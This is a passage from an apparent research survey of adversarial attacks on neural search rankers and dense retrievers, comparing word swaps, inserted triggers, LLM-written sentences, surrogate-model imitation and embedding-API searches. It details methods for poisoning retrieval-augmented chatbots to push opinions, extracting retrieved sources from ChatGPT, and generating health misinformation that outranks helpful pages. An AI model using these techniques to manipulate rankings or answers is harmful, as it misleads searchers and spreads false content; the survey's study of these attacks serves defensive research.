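| PRADA, white-box | 96.7 / 17.8 | 97.7 / 20.1 | 69.8 / 11.6 | 59.6 / 7.4 |
| Insert at the start | 56.6 / 8.2 | 44.2 / 4.2 | 57.5 / 9.2 | 50.2 / 5.6 |
| Replace the most similar word | 38.1 / 4.6 | 30.9 / 2.1 | 53.8 / 7.5 | 45.5 / 4.3 |
| Insert at the best of 20 positions | 91.0 / 13.0 | 87.1 / 9.5 | 65.2 / 11.8 | 59.5 / 8.0 |

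The 91% figure applies only to BERT on the 2019 queries, and monoT5 was considerably harder to fool. Still, the best one-word attack changed at most 1.5% of the text on average, while PRADA changed 3.6% to 13.8%. The two were about equally effective on monoT5.

Insertion beat substitution in every column, and position mattered a great deal for BERT. An attacker who can see the ranker's scores may not need gradients to find a good position, because MS MARCO passages are short enough to try every gap between words.

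It is less clear how much the choice of word matters. Karmakar and colleagues did not insert an unrelated word for comparison, and keeping the best of 20 attempts would raise the success rate of almost any word. That comparison would be useful because the ordinary noun in Parry and colleagues' tests worked almost as well on monoT5-base as the words from the model's prompt.

Documents ranked between about 40 and 80 were the easiest to move. Karmakar and colleagues suggest that those near the top already score close to the maximum, while those near the bottom are too far from the query's topic for one word to help. Wu and colleagues saw a similar pattern with PRADA on web documents, where success was lowest for ranks 11 to 20 (84.5%) and dipped again for ranks 91 to 100 (87.5%).

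An average gain of 13 places does limited damage when it moves a document from 60th to 47th, where hardly any searcher would see it. Karmakar and colleagues argue that such a move can still matter in systems with several ranking stages, because each stage passes on only the top part of its list. That is plausible for a document just below the cutoff, but they didn't test such a system.

### Whether anyone would notice

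The PRADA and one-word studies both use the Universal Sentence Encoder, a model that turns a text into a vector, to measure how well an edit preserves meaning. The score is the cosine similarity between the vectors of the original and edited texts. Karmakar and colleagues report 0.96 to 0.98 for their one-word edits, and Wu and colleagues report 0.95 for PRADA on web documents.

These scores are weak evidence. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, replaced up to ten words in news texts and measured similarity with the same encoder. The similarity stayed above roughly 0.80 even when the new words were random common ones, and antonyms scored about as high as synonyms. An edit that changes one word in 60 will therefore get a high score with almost any replacement.

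Chiang and Lee also examined the counter-fitted vectors that supply PRADA's synonyms. Of a word's 30 nearest neighbours, on average 0.22 were synonyms in the sense the sentence required, 1.01 were synonyms in some other sense, 1.55 were other forms of the same word, and the remaining 27 or so were none of these. Chiang and Lee identified synonyms using the dictionary WordNet, which is a strict standard, since a word can fit a sentence without being a listed synonym. But PRADA does make the kinds of bad substitution these figures would lead one to expect. Chen and colleagues show it changing "bond" to "bondage" in advice about carrying a baby. In an example in *EMPRA* (Bigdeli, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2024), it changes "minerals" to "metallurgical" and "you are taking" to "you are took".

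Three of the ranking studies asked people to judge whether documents looked normal or manipulated. The figures below are the share of judgements that a document looked normal.

| Study | Material and raters | Originals | PRADA | Query words pasted in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wu and colleagues | 360 long web documents per version, three raters | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| Chen and colleagues | 32 passages per method, two raters | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
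| *EMPRA* | 32 passages per method, two raters | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.50 |

The type of text probably explains much of the disagreement. Fifteen changed words are easier to miss in a long web page than a few are in a three-sentence passage. Wu and colleagues also pasted in long runs of repeated query words, whereas the other two studies added the query once. Even on the long documents, PRADA's edits scored only 1.37 out of 2 for keeping the original meaning. The *EMPRA* figures are weak evidence because the raters judged half of the untouched passages to be manipulated.

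Automatic checks give clearer evidence that PRADA made the short passages less fluent. Chen and colleagues found that it raised average perplexity from 37 to 94 on passages that started between ranks 51 and 100. In a separate sample, the grammar checker Grammarly found 1.8 errors per passage before the attack and 5.5 after it. Pasting in the query raised perplexity only to 45, so PRADA did worse than this crude attack on fluency as well as on rank.

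The largest human study comes from outside search. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) showed 378 people reviews of up to 50 words. Nine word-replacement attacks had altered some of the reviews to fool a sentiment classifier. Participants suspected that a computer had changed 60.3% of the altered texts and 21.4% of the originals, and their suspicion grew with the number of changed words. They also assigned the wrong sentiment to 28% of the altered texts and 11% of the originals. Many of the edits had therefore changed what the text meant to a reader. The questionnaire told participants that a program might have replaced some words, which would have made them more watchful than someone skimming search results. But the study undermines the assumption that word replacements go unnoticed in short texts.

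Dyrmishi and colleagues didn't test insertions, and Karmakar and colleagues report no human ratings, so nobody has shown that the one-word attack is imperceptible. The attack also has no fluency check. Inserting a word before the first sentence leaves it unconnected to the text, and the white-box version puts it wherever the score is highest. Swapping the word in for a similar one should read most naturally, but that variant was the least effective on both rankers.

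Inserting a query-related word is closer to small-scale keyword stuffing than to a subtle change of wording. Synonym attacks can also add query words, but less openly. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the query is about when you can "wear" a baby on your back, and one of PRADA's edits changes "carry your baby" to "wear your baby". Adding so few query words helps the attacker because genuine pages on the topic use them too, so a spam filter that counts repetitions won't detect the change.

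## Adding phrases and sentences that raise a document's rank

A synonym attack can only replace words already in the document. Inserting new text gives an attacker far more freedom, and in most tests it moves the document up many more places in the ranking. The first insertion attacks added strings of loosely connected words. Newer ones add sentences that read naturally, some of them close to what an honest editor would add.

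### Strings that work across queries

A trigger is a short optimized string that an attacker adds to a document to raise its score. Wang, Lyu and Anand (2022), in *BERT Rankers are Brittle*, looked for triggers with full access to a BERT reranker's weights. Their search, adapted from an earlier method called HotFlip, puts a few placeholder tokens (words or word pieces) into the document. It then estimates how much the relevance score $\Phi$ would change if a token $v$ from the vocabulary replaced the current token $x_i$:

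$$\Delta\Phi\approx(v-x_i)^\top\,\nabla_{x_i}\Phi(q,\,d\odot x)$$

Here $v$ and $x_i$ are the tokens' input vectors, and $d\odot x$ is the document containing the trigger $x$. A single gradient gives an estimate for every token in the vocabulary. The search keeps the most promising candidates and repeats until the score stops rising.

Their local attack runs this search separately for each query and document. The global attack looks for one trigger that works for a whole set of queries:

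$$\max_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{(q,d)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\Phi(q,\,d\odot x)\big]$$

Minimizing the same expression gives a trigger that pushes documents down.

In ranked lists of 100 MS MARCO passages, three tokens from the local attack were enough, on average, to lift a passage from the bottom half into the top three. Three random tokens had far less effect. Long web pages were harder to move, but five tokens still moved them about 80% of the maximum possible distance. Global triggers were less effective than local ones.

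About half of the tokens that the local attack chose for promotion were words from the query, so the attack was partly a form of query injection. The other half are harder to explain. Words for natural disasters repeatedly appeared for unrelated queries, and the global trigger contained some of them along with words about religion and childbirth. In the demotion tests, one everyday adjective recurred across many queries. Adding the five most frequent demotion tokens to every top-ranked document lowered it by 83 places on average. The trigger from the global search lowered it by 79, so that search had evidently not found the best combination.

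These recurring words were not common in the collection and were not strongly associated with the relevance labels. Wang and colleagues suggest that BERT may have picked up a bias during pretraining, since words about nature, religion, ethnicity and medicine recurred on both of their datasets. But the test queries were also skewed toward some topics. For example, about 24 of the 200 queries for the web pages concerned diseases. Both rankers also started from the same pretrained BERT, so comparing them can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of the search data. Repeating the test on a ranker with different pretraining would help separate them.

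Song and colleagues had already inserted optimized text into documents in 2020, in their work on semantic collisions. A semantic collision is a text that a model judges similar to another text with an unrelated meaning. Song and colleagues showed that a collision could raise an irrelevant document's rank for a query, as *Order-Disorder* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2022) recounts. This attack also needed the target model's weights, and a perplexity filter can catch gibberish collisions.

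### Making a trigger more fluent

*Order-Disorder* tries to remove both weaknesses with an attack called PAT. Like PRADA, it takes its gradients from a surrogate model, but it builds a trigger one word at a time:

1. A language model scores every possible next word, given the trigger so far.
2. The search adds a bonus for words that appear in an "anchor" passage, a competitor from the same results, and for similar words. It then shifts the scores in the direction that helps the trigger against the anchor in the surrogate's ranking.
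3. It tries the highest-scoring words and rates each extended trigger on the full objective.
4. It keeps the best few partial triggers and repeats until they reach the set length.

In outline, the full objective is a weighted sum of three losses:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{rank}+\lambda_1\,\mathcal{L}_{fluency}+\lambda_2\,\mathcal{L}_{next}$$

The first loss term is low when the surrogate scores the trigger above the anchor. The second is low when a language model assigns the trigger a high probability. The third is low when BERT's next-sentence predictor rates the passage as a plausible continuation of the trigger.

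PAT raised the rank of nearly 98% of the passages that started between ranks 995 and 1,000, and moved nearly 40% of them into the top 100. Chen and colleagues compared PAT with Wang and colleagues' unconstrained triggers on passages that started between ranks 51 and 100. Each attack could add up to 12 tokens and used a surrogate that closely matched the target. PAT moved 30.6% of the passages into the top ten, and the unconstrained triggers moved 81.3%. Average perplexity was 37 for the untouched passages, 51 with PAT and 108 with the unconstrained triggers.

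The fluency terms therefore made PAT much less effective, and its text still wasn't very fluent. Pasting in the query beat PAT on both measures, putting 86.9% of these passages in the top ten. PAT's advantage is that it leaves no exact copy of the query for a filter to find.

PAT writes a separate trigger for each query, while a real attacker would usually want one page to rank for many wordings of the same question. Liu and Zhang (2023), in *Topic-oriented Adversarial Attacks against Black-box Neural Ranking Models*, define that task. For a group $G$ of queries on one topic, the goal amounts to

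$$\max_{p}\;\sum_{q\in G}\mathbf{1}\big[\mathrm{Rank}(q,d\oplus p)<\mathrm{Rank}(q,d)\big]$$

where the bracket counts 1 for each query that ranks the edited document higher than the original. Their attack, TARA, uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which sequence of edits to make. The edits themselves are of the kinds used in PRADA and PAT, and the reward depends on how many queries in the group they help. For the rice-cooker shop, the group might contain questions about reheating, storing and freezing cooked rice. This setting is closer to real search marketing than the one-query tests that make up most of this research.

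### Sentences that connect the query to the document

Chen and colleagues dropped the idea of optimizing the words themselves. Their attack, IDEM, gives the language model BART the query and the document with a blank between them, and BART fills the blank with a sentence that fits both. A short lead-in before the blank prompts BART to state a fact. The attack collects up to 500 such sentences of at most 12 words and tries each one at every sentence boundary in the document. It picks the version with the highest score:

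$$\mathrm{score}=\alpha\cdot\mathrm{coherence}+(1-\alpha)\cdot\mathrm{relevance}$$

A next-sentence predictor scores coherence, and a surrogate ranker scores relevance. The surrogate is only used to choose among finished sentences, so a poor one harms this attack less than it harms PAT.

With the closely matched surrogate, IDEM brought 87.4% of the passages from ranks 51 to 100 into the top ten. Pasting in the query did about as well, but IDEM kept perplexity at the level of the untouched passages. With a surrogate trained on a different question-answering dataset, the figure fell to 65.3%. The share of bottom-ranked passages that reached the top ten fell from 54.3% to 33.5% with the least effective of four lead-in wordings.

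*EMPRA* starts from the document's own sentences. It turns a sentence into a vector $e$ and moves it step by step towards the vector $e_A$ of an anchor text:

$$e^{(t+1)}=e^{(t)}+\eta\cdot\mathrm{clip}\Big(\nabla_e\cos\big(e^{(t)},e_A\big),\,-\epsilon,\,\epsilon\Big)$$

The anchor can be the query, the top-ranked document or the sentence in that document most similar to the original sentence. The clip function limits each step so the vector keeps some of the original meaning. After each step, a second model converts the vector back into words, revising the text until its vector is close to the target. The attack inserts the finished sentence into the document and chooses among the candidates using a weighted score like IDEM's.

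EMPRA moved 95.6% of the passages from ranks 51 to 100 into the top ten when it used a surrogate trained on the target's rankings for 6,837 queries. With four generic rankers not trained on the target's output, the figure was between 74.3% and 85.2%, although the method is described as "surrogate-agnostic". Pasting in the query did slightly better than that. EMPRA also adds more text than IDEM, about 30 tokens compared with 12, which may account for some of its lead.

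An attacker can also combine edits of different sizes. Liu, de Rijke and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-granular Adversarial Attacks against Black-box Neural Ranking Models*, use reinforcement learning to choose among PRADA's word swaps, rephrasings from BART and PAT's triggers. One agent finds the vulnerable places in the document, and another decides which edits to make and in what order. At each step $t$ the reward is

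$$r^t=\begin{cases}-1 & \text{if the surrogate's score falls}\\[2pt] r^t_{att}/|p^t|+\beta\,r^t_{nat} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $r^t_{att}$ is the gain in relevance score, $|p^t|$ is the number of words changed, and $r^t_{nat}$ is ChatGPT's rating of naturalness. Dividing by the number of words stops the agents from always choosing whole sentences. The combined attack beat each single type of edit on two collections of web documents. But a later team found no public code and too little detail to reproduce it, and *EMPRA* describes the gains from reinforcement learning as slight for the computing time.

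### Attacks written by large language models

A large language model can write an entire document instead of a sentence. *Few-Shot Adversarial Attacks against Neural Ranking Models* (2025) tests this with health misinformation. The attacker shows a model a few harmful documents and the queries they matched, then asks it to write a new one for another query. In one version the examples are about the same question, and in the other they come from unrelated topics.

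The tests used 81 health questions from the TREC tracks of 2020 and 2021, for which assessors had labelled documents as helpful or harmful. Documents generated with examples from unrelated topics outranked helpful ones 90% of the time, averaged over several neural rankers. This figure compares them only with helpful documents, so it doesn't show where they would rank in a full results list. The attack needs no access to the ranker, no optimization and no existing false document on the topic.

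Bigdeli, Khosrojerdi and colleagues (2026), in *Led to Mislead*, trained language models specifically to write sentences that raise a document's rank. Their method, CRAFT, has three stages. First, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model reads the query, the target passage and the five top-ranked passages, and proposes sentences. The target ranker tests each one at different positions, and the Qwen model revises the best for up to five rounds. Second, the researchers fine-tune a larger model on the sentences that produced the biggest gains. Third, they show the model pairs in which one sentence $s^+$ reached the top ten and another $s^-$ just missed, and minimize

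$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[\log\pi(s^+)-\log\pi(s^-)\big]\Big)$$

where $\pi(s)$ is the probability that the model writes sentence $s$, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ sets how strongly the preference counts. This teaches the model to favour the winning sentence. The third stage raised the share of passages from ranks 51 to 100 that reached the top ten from 25.6% to 44.5%.

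Bigdeli and colleagues also tested the attacks on RankZephyr, an LLM reranker with 7 billion parameters that orders 20 passages at a time. CRAFT raised the rank of 88.7% of the easier targets, compared with 75.9% for AttChain, the best older attack, which has an LLM rewrite the document in five steps. But these figures count any rise in rank, and only 19.0% of CRAFT's passages and 15.9% of AttChain's reached the top ten. Among the early triggers, PAT raised only 22.5% of the passages and Wang and colleagues' method only 27.1%, and the average passage fell by about one place. Fluent sentences seem to transfer to LLM rerankers far better than strings tuned to one model.

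### Comparing success, fluency and cost

The table covers targets that the main cross-encoder, MiniLM, first ranked between 51 and 100, though the last two columns also include passages from the bottom of the ranking. The first results column comes from *EMPRA*, where the attackers had the closely matched surrogate. The remaining columns come from Bigdeli and colleagues, who reran the older attacks on new queries. Acceptability is a classifier's score, from 0 to 1, for whether a text is well formed.

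| Attack | Tokens added | Top ten, matched surrogate (%) | Top ten, 2026 test (%) | Top ten on RankZephyr (%) | Perplexity | Acceptability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No attack | 0 | – | – | – | 45 | 0.8 |
| Wang and colleagues' triggers | 12 | 81.3 | 12.9 | 0.6 | 135 | 0.2 |
| PAT | 6 | 30.6 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 55 | 0.5 |
| IDEM | 12 | 87.4 | 32.1 | 9.6 | 44 | 0.7 |
| EMPRA | 30 | 95.6 | 43.5 | 13.5 | 40 | 0.6 |
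| AttChain | 22 | – | 34.5 | 15.9 | 47 | 0.6 |
| CRAFT | 20 | – | 44.5 | 19.0 | 43 | 0.8 |

EMPRA's drop from 95.6% to 43.5% has two likely causes. First, 125 of the 200 queries in the 2026 test (62.5%) were ones for which CRAFT's own first stage had failed to produce a large enough gain, compared with 12.5% of the original sample. Second, the older attacks seem to have used a generic surrogate. On the TREC 2019 queries, which were not selected by CRAFT's first-stage results, the older attacks' results are close to those that earlier studies got with generic surrogates and far below those with a matched one.

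CRAFT, by contrast, learned directly from the target model's rankings, so its narrow lead over EMPRA on the easier passages is not good evidence that it is the stronger attack. Its lead was larger on the passages that started at the very bottom. CRAFT moved 22.2% of these into the top ten, compared with 10.7% for EMPRA and 12.2% for AttChain.

CRAFT has a clearer advantage in fluency. Its passages match the originals in perplexity and acceptability scores, and a spam detector flagged both about equally often. Low perplexity alone is a poor measure of fluency, since EMPRA has the lowest perplexity in the table but scored worse on acceptability and was flagged as spam more often.

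The methods differ in how much computation and access to the target they need. For a passage of four sentences, IDEM may have to score 2,500 versions, because each of its 500 sentences can go in five positions. EMPRA would score only 60 if it used all three anchors, but it would first have to turn vectors into text 300 times. AttChain has to keep querying the target while it rewrites. CRAFT needs a large training run on four GPUs, after which one GPU can write the sentences. Its published procedure still uses a ranker to score every candidate and keep the best, although Bigdeli and colleagues say that the trained model needs no further access to the target. Few-shot prompting needs the least, only a few examples and a call to a language model.

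*EMPRA* tested a far simpler approach, in which GPT-4 rewrote each passage to rank higher for the query while keeping its content. This moved 65.0% of the passages originally ranked 51 to 100 into the top ten. Grammarly scored the rewritten passages 87 and the originals 83.

### When the edit makes the document better

A rise in rank alone doesn't prove an attack, because an edit can also make a document more relevant. Suppose the rice-cooker shop adds "Many of our customers reheat cooked rice the next day." The page mentions the topic but still doesn't answer the question, so any gain in rank is undeserved. If the shop instead adds a sentence explaining when cooked rice is safe to reheat, the page answers the question and ought to rise.

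Studies of inserted sentences mostly don't separate these cases. They measure how similar the edited passage is to the original and how natural it looks. Raters for IDEM and EMPRA judged whether passages seemed manipulated, but weren't asked whether the passages now answered the query. In one of EMPRA's examples, the query is whether anyone can take prenatal vitamins, and the target passage, which is about these vitamins, ranks 91st. EMPRA's inserted sentence answers the query directly and moves the passage to first. If the answer is right, much of that gain is deserved. IDEM's sentence for the same passage is fluent but muddles who can take the vitamins, and it still moves the passage to second.

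CRAFT's training sentences must not answer the query or contain it, but they must include at least five key terms from the query and the top-ranked passages, or close equivalents. In one example, the query asks how to fill out an income tax return. CRAFT adds a sentence that says little more than to check each section carefully, and the passage rises from 72nd place to fourth, which is a clear failure by the ranker. The trained model doesn't always follow the rule against answering the query. For "what is oxycodone", it adds a sentence identifying the drug as a prescribed opioid, which is a direct answer. The passage, a personal story about withdrawal, still fails to reach the top ranks.

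Targets from the bottom of the list are less ambiguous because they are usually about something else. An answer inserted there may be useful, but the searcher has to find it in an unrelated page. Bigdeli and colleagues had a language model classify 100 failed attacks on such passages, and it attributed 67 to a topic mismatch. In one of these, the ranker was right not to promote a passage about waiting times for disability hearings with an added sentence about the length of a day on Venus.

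Having assessors grade each passage for relevance before and after the edit would show how much of a rise in rank reflected greater relevance. These grades wouldn't be enough for health misinformation, because a false document about whether a vitamin cures COVID-19 is on topic and answers the question. A ranker trained only to judge relevance may score that document correctly and still rank it above an accurate one.

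## Attacking a ranker without seeing inside it

Many of the attacks described so far use the ranker's gradients, which commercial search operators keep private. An outsider usually sees only the order of the results. Some services also return a relevance score or an embedding for any text, while a chatbot that searches the web may show only its answer. Researchers have optimized documents using each of these kinds of feedback.

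The most direct attack is trial and error on the target itself, as in PRADA. This would be slow on a live search engine, because the attacker would have to wait for the engine to re-index the page after every edit. Imitation avoids most of the waiting, because the attacker tests edits on a surrogate and submits only the finished document.

### Copying a reranker from its rankings

In *Order-Disorder*, the paper that introduced PAT, Liu and colleagues tested imitation on two open cross-encoders, MiniLM and BERT-Large, which they treated as black boxes. The attack on MiniLM had six steps:

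1. Send the target 6,980 MS MARCO queries. For each one, MiniLM reranks the 1,000 passages that BM25 found.
2. Record the order. The attacker keeps the top 25 passages and four random others from the list, which gives about 400 pairs per query and 2.7 million pairs in total.
3. Train a BERT cross-encoder to put the two passages of each pair in the same order as the target did.
4. Compare the surrogate's rankings with the target's on other queries.
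5. Write a trigger using the surrogate's gradients, here with PAT's word-by-word search.
6. Add the trigger to the passage and submit the result to the target.

Slightly simplified, the loss in the third step is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(s(q,p_i)-s(q,p_j)\big)$$

where $p_i$ is the passage that the target ranked higher, $s$ is the surrogate's score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. If the surrogate scores $p_i$ at 2 and $p_j$ at 1, the loss is 0.31. If it scores them the other way round, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes the two scores apart in the right direction. The loss depends only on the target's ordering, so the attacker needs neither its scores nor any relevance labels.

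On the 43 judged TREC 2019 queries, the surrogate and MiniLM shared 77% of their top ten passages. That is about as close as two models of this type can be expected to get, since two copies trained with identical settings but different random seeds shared 75%. But the figure overstates what the surrogate learned from MiniLM in particular, because good rankers tend to place the same passages near the top. A surrogate trained on BERT-Large's rankings still shared 68% of MiniLM's top ten. The attacker had also first trained the surrogate on Natural Questions, a public set of Google queries and Wikipedia passages. Without that step, the overlap with MiniLM was 72%.

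Liu and colleagues tested the attack on 100 queries, each with 1,000 ranked passages. For each query, they added a six-word trigger to each of the five lowest-ranked passages. The table shows how well the triggers worked on the surrogate and the two targets.

| Model used to write the trigger | Model tested | Top 50 (%) | Top 100 (%) | Average places gained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Surrogate of MiniLM | The same surrogate | 15.6 | 25.8 | 486 |
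| Surrogate of MiniLM | MiniLM | 10.2 | 15.2 | 373 |
| Surrogate of BERT-Large | MiniLM | 3.8 | 6.0 | 269 |
| BERT trained only on public MS MARCO data | MiniLM | 2.4 | – | – |
| Surrogate of BERT-Large | The same surrogate | 14.2 | 22.0 | 472 |
| Surrogate of BERT-Large | BERT-Large | 14.4 | 21.6 | 417 |
| Surrogate of MiniLM | BERT-Large | 13.2 | 19.4 | 316 |

These results are for PAT with both its fluency terms. The higher success rates given earlier match versions with one or both terms removed.

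The MiniLM rows show the clearest benefit from imitation. Triggers from a surrogate trained on MiniLM's own rankings put four times as many passages in MiniLM's top 50 as triggers from one trained on public data alone. For BERT-Large, which target the surrogate had copied made little difference, possibly because the surrogates were BERT models themselves. Top-ten agreement between surrogate and target is also a poor guide to how well an attack will transfer. The BERT-Large surrogate agreed less with its target (71%) than the MiniLM surrogate did, yet its triggers lost almost none of their effectiveness when moved to the target.

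An attacker who doesn't care about being noticed can still do better by pasting the query into the passage. Doing this put 89.8% of bottom-ranked passages in MiniLM's top 100.

### Copying a dense retriever

In a two-stage system, the attacker sees the retriever's choices only after a reranker has reordered them. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks against Dense Retrieval Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) simulated this with coCondenser as the dense retriever and PROP, a cross-encoder, as the reranker. The attacker tries to get an excluded document onto the retriever's candidate list.

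Their surrogate is a dense retriever trained on the final rankings. For each query, the top result $d^+$ serves as the relevant document. The lower results are hard negatives, documents close enough to the topic that the model has to learn fine distinctions, and results for other queries are easy negatives. In compact form, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\frac{f(q,d^+)}{f(q,d^+)+\sum_{d^-}f(q,d^-)}$$

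where $f$ is the surrogate's relevance score and $d^-$ runs over both kinds of negatives. The loss falls as the top result outscores everything else.

The attack itself, MCARA, uses contrastive learning, which pulls some vectors together and pushes others apart. A page's vector could move toward the query's current results in several directions. For the question about reheating rice, some results may be about food poisoning, others about storage and others about microwaves. MCARA clusters the results' embeddings and takes the center $v_i$ of each cluster. It also splits the target document's embedding into several "views" $w_i$, one per cluster, and minimizes

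$$\mathcal{L}_{CL}=-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{\exp(w_i\cdot v_i/\tau)}{\exp(w_i\cdot v_i/\tau)+\sum_j\exp(w_i\cdot u_j/\tau)}$$

The vectors $u_j$ belong to the document's current neighbours outside the candidate list, and $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss separates near from far. For the rice-cooker shop, the loss pulls the page toward advice about rice and away from other cooker advertisements. MCARA then uses the gradients of this loss to pick important words and replaces them with synonyms, much as PRADA does. It draws the synonyms from words in the current results and rejects any that make a sentence too improbable.

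The next table shows the share of target documents that entered the candidate list, by starting rank. The list holds 100 web documents or 1,000 passages.

| Attack | Documents, ranks 101–200 | Documents, 201–1,000 | Documents, below 1,000 | Passages, ranks 1,000–2,000 | Passages, 2,000–10,000 | Passages, below 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Query words written over the text | 88.1 | 58.0 | 35.8 | 79.0 | 50.8 | 27.6 |
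| PAT | 70.2 | 36.0 | 27.1 | 62.3 | 30.0 | 23.4 |
| PRADA | 74.7 | 43.1 | 33.0 | 68.2 | 39.9 | 31.5 |
| MCARA | 92.3 | 66.5 | 50.2 | 83.1 | 57.3 | 41.1 |

PAT and PRADA, two attacks designed for rerankers, did worse than crude keyword spam in all but one column of the results. Liu and colleagues argue that a cross-encoder compares the query and document word by word, so an attack on it looks for individual words that match well, whereas a dense retriever responds to the document's overall position among millions of others. That explanation is plausible, but the comparison with PAT is uneven because PAT added only five or ten tokens, while the other attacks could change 20 or 50 words.

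It is also unclear how much the multiple views contribute. A single-view version of MCARA got 44.1% of the lowest-ranked documents onto the list, so most of MCARA's advantage over PRADA on these documents must come from other parts of the method. On the lowest-ranked passages, however, the single-view version did no better than PRADA. Entering a list of 1,000 passages is also only a first step, and just 15.3% of the lowest-ranked passages reached the retriever's top 100.

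### Working with ten results

A search page typically shows about ten results, far fewer than those experiments assume. To collect more, *SentAttack* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sends each of the ten results back to the system as a new query. One round yields up to 100 further documents. *SentAttack* then trains a surrogate retriever, using the original ten results as relevant examples and the further documents as hard negatives.

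For the attack, they collect documents related to the target query in the same way, cluster them and choose five central ones. They append each of these to the target document, which makes five candidates. They then swap synonyms to minimize

$$\lambda\,\lVert e_{\tilde d}-c\rVert^2+(1-\lambda)\big(1-\cos(e_{\tilde d},e_q)\big)$$

Here $e_{\tilde d}$ is the surrogate's embedding of the combined document, $c$ is the embedding of the appended document, $e_q$ is the query's embedding, and $\lambda$ is 0.4.

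SentAttack brought 34.9% of web documents from below rank 1,000 into the retriever's top ten, compared with 24.4% for MCARA. The comparison was not controlled, because the figures for the older attacks seem to come from a 2023 paper rather than from new runs. For targets grouped by starting rank, they are almost identical to the figures in that paper, even though the two studies sampled different numbers of queries and used different list sizes.

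A more informative test compares SentAttack, which relies on a surrogate model, with a white-box version that uses the target's own gradients. On a mixed set of web documents, the surrogate version put 35.2% in the top ten and the white-box version 38.8%. The shares of passages reaching the top 100 were 32.7% and 34.5%. Without access to the target model, the attack's success rate was only about two to four percentage points lower.

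Part of the attack's success may be legitimate, though. If the rice-cooker shop copies an entire food-safety article below its advertisement, the page does answer the question. The attack was also much less effective against the reranker, PROP. When Wei and colleagues gave PROP the web documents that had got past the retriever, those from ranks 101 to 200 landed at an average position of 63.5 out of 100, and those from below rank 1,000 at 89.7. Both are worse than the average of about 50 expected from random placement.

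### Copying the search step behind a chatbot

A retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system gives the attacker less information because it shows an answer instead of a ranked list. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *FlippedRAG*, recovered some of the missing information by asking ChatGPT, with web search on, to repeat the source text it had retrieved. In their March 2025 test, ChatGPT repeated the text word for word, and the text matched the web pages it cited.

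The attack uses similar requests to make a RAG system reveal its retrieved passages. The attacker then trains a surrogate retriever, using those passages as positive examples and randomly chosen, less relevant documents as negatives. This provides less information than a ranked list, because the passages show which documents the retriever chose but the negatives are only guesses. Finally, the attacker takes documents that argue for one side of a controversial question and adds triggers optimized on the surrogate, so that the retriever returns mostly documents supporting that side.

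Across four subject areas, the opinion in the answers moved by an average of 50% in the attacker's direction, and a user study found a 20% shift in readers' views. These figures combine the effect of the triggers with the language model's tendency to follow its sources, so they don't measure how closely the surrogate matched the retriever. The attack also assumes unlimited questions and a model that repeats its sources.

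### Random search through an embedding API

Some attackers don't need a surrogate. Companies such as OpenAI sell access to embedding models through an API that takes a text and returns its vector. The model's weights stay secret, but the attacker can measure exactly how close any draft is to any query.

Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026), in *TROPT*, a software toolkit for optimizing text against neural models, used this to attack OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. As in their earlier work, each planted passage is a fixed message $m$ followed by a trigger $t$. The search looks for

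$$\max_t\ \cos\Big(E(m\oplus t),\ \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}E(q)\Big)$$

where $E$ is the embedding the API returns and $Q$ is a sample of queries on the chosen topic. The algorithm replaces a short run of tokens at a random position, requests the new embedding, and keeps the change if the similarity rises. In the settings Ben-Tov and Sharif used to benchmark this algorithm, it tries 128 versions per step and starts over after 50 steps without progress. A genetic algorithm works on the same principle but keeps a whole population of texts, which it mutates and recombines.

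They attacked two retrievers, using gradients for the open model E5 and only API access for the OpenAI model. For each, they built ten passages from 61 MS MARCO queries about Harry Potter, added them to the full collection of about eight million passages, and tested 62 other queries on the same topic. At least one planted passage reached the top ten for 72–76% of the test queries, so the API-only attack succeeded at least 72% of the time. The four-point difference is only two or three queries, and results from one topic are weak evidence of how the attack would do on others.

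Even so, the lack of gradients evidently wasn't much of an obstacle. Likewise, in the toolkit's benchmark on LLM jailbreaks, which are texts that get a chatbot to ignore its safety training, a method that replaced the gradient with random numbers did about as well as GCG, a standard gradient-based method, with the same amount of compute.

An attacker can learn much more from an embedding API than from a search box, because every draft gets a precise numerical score, even if it would rank far from the top. The attacker sends the drafts to the company that sells the embeddings, so the search operator would see nothing until the finished passages appeared in its collection. But the attacker has to know which embedding model the search system uses.

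### Moving a passage unchanged to another model

Li and colleagues tested an attacker with no access at all to the target retriever. They used full access to each of eight dense retrievers to optimize 50 passages against it, then added those passages to the collections searched by the other seven. The tests covered MS MARCO and two question-answering datasets, with five random seeds. For every pair of models, fewer than 1% of queries returned any planted passage in the top 20.

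Some of these pairs had little chance of succeeding, because the passages written for a retriever called GTE never reached the top 20 even on GTE itself. The passages written for Contriever are better evidence about transfer, since they reached the top 20 for 89–99% of queries on Contriever and still failed on every other model.

This experiment tested direct transfer, or whether a passage tuned to one model's embedding space also suits another's. The passages were strings of word fragments in several languages, with little meaning that could carry over to another model. A surrogate attack instead trains a model on the target's output, then optimizes against that model. The results for MiniLM suggest that training on the target's output matters, since triggers from a model trained only on public data did much worse than triggers from the surrogate.

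The success rates are not comparable, because Li and colleagues' passages had to rank highly for queries the attacker had never seen, in collections of millions, whereas *Order-Disorder*, MCARA and SentAttack each altered one document for one known query. Li and colleagues left surrogates out because training a good copy of a large retriever is expensive and a failed attack might only mean that the copy was bad. They describe surrogate attacks on these models as an open threat.

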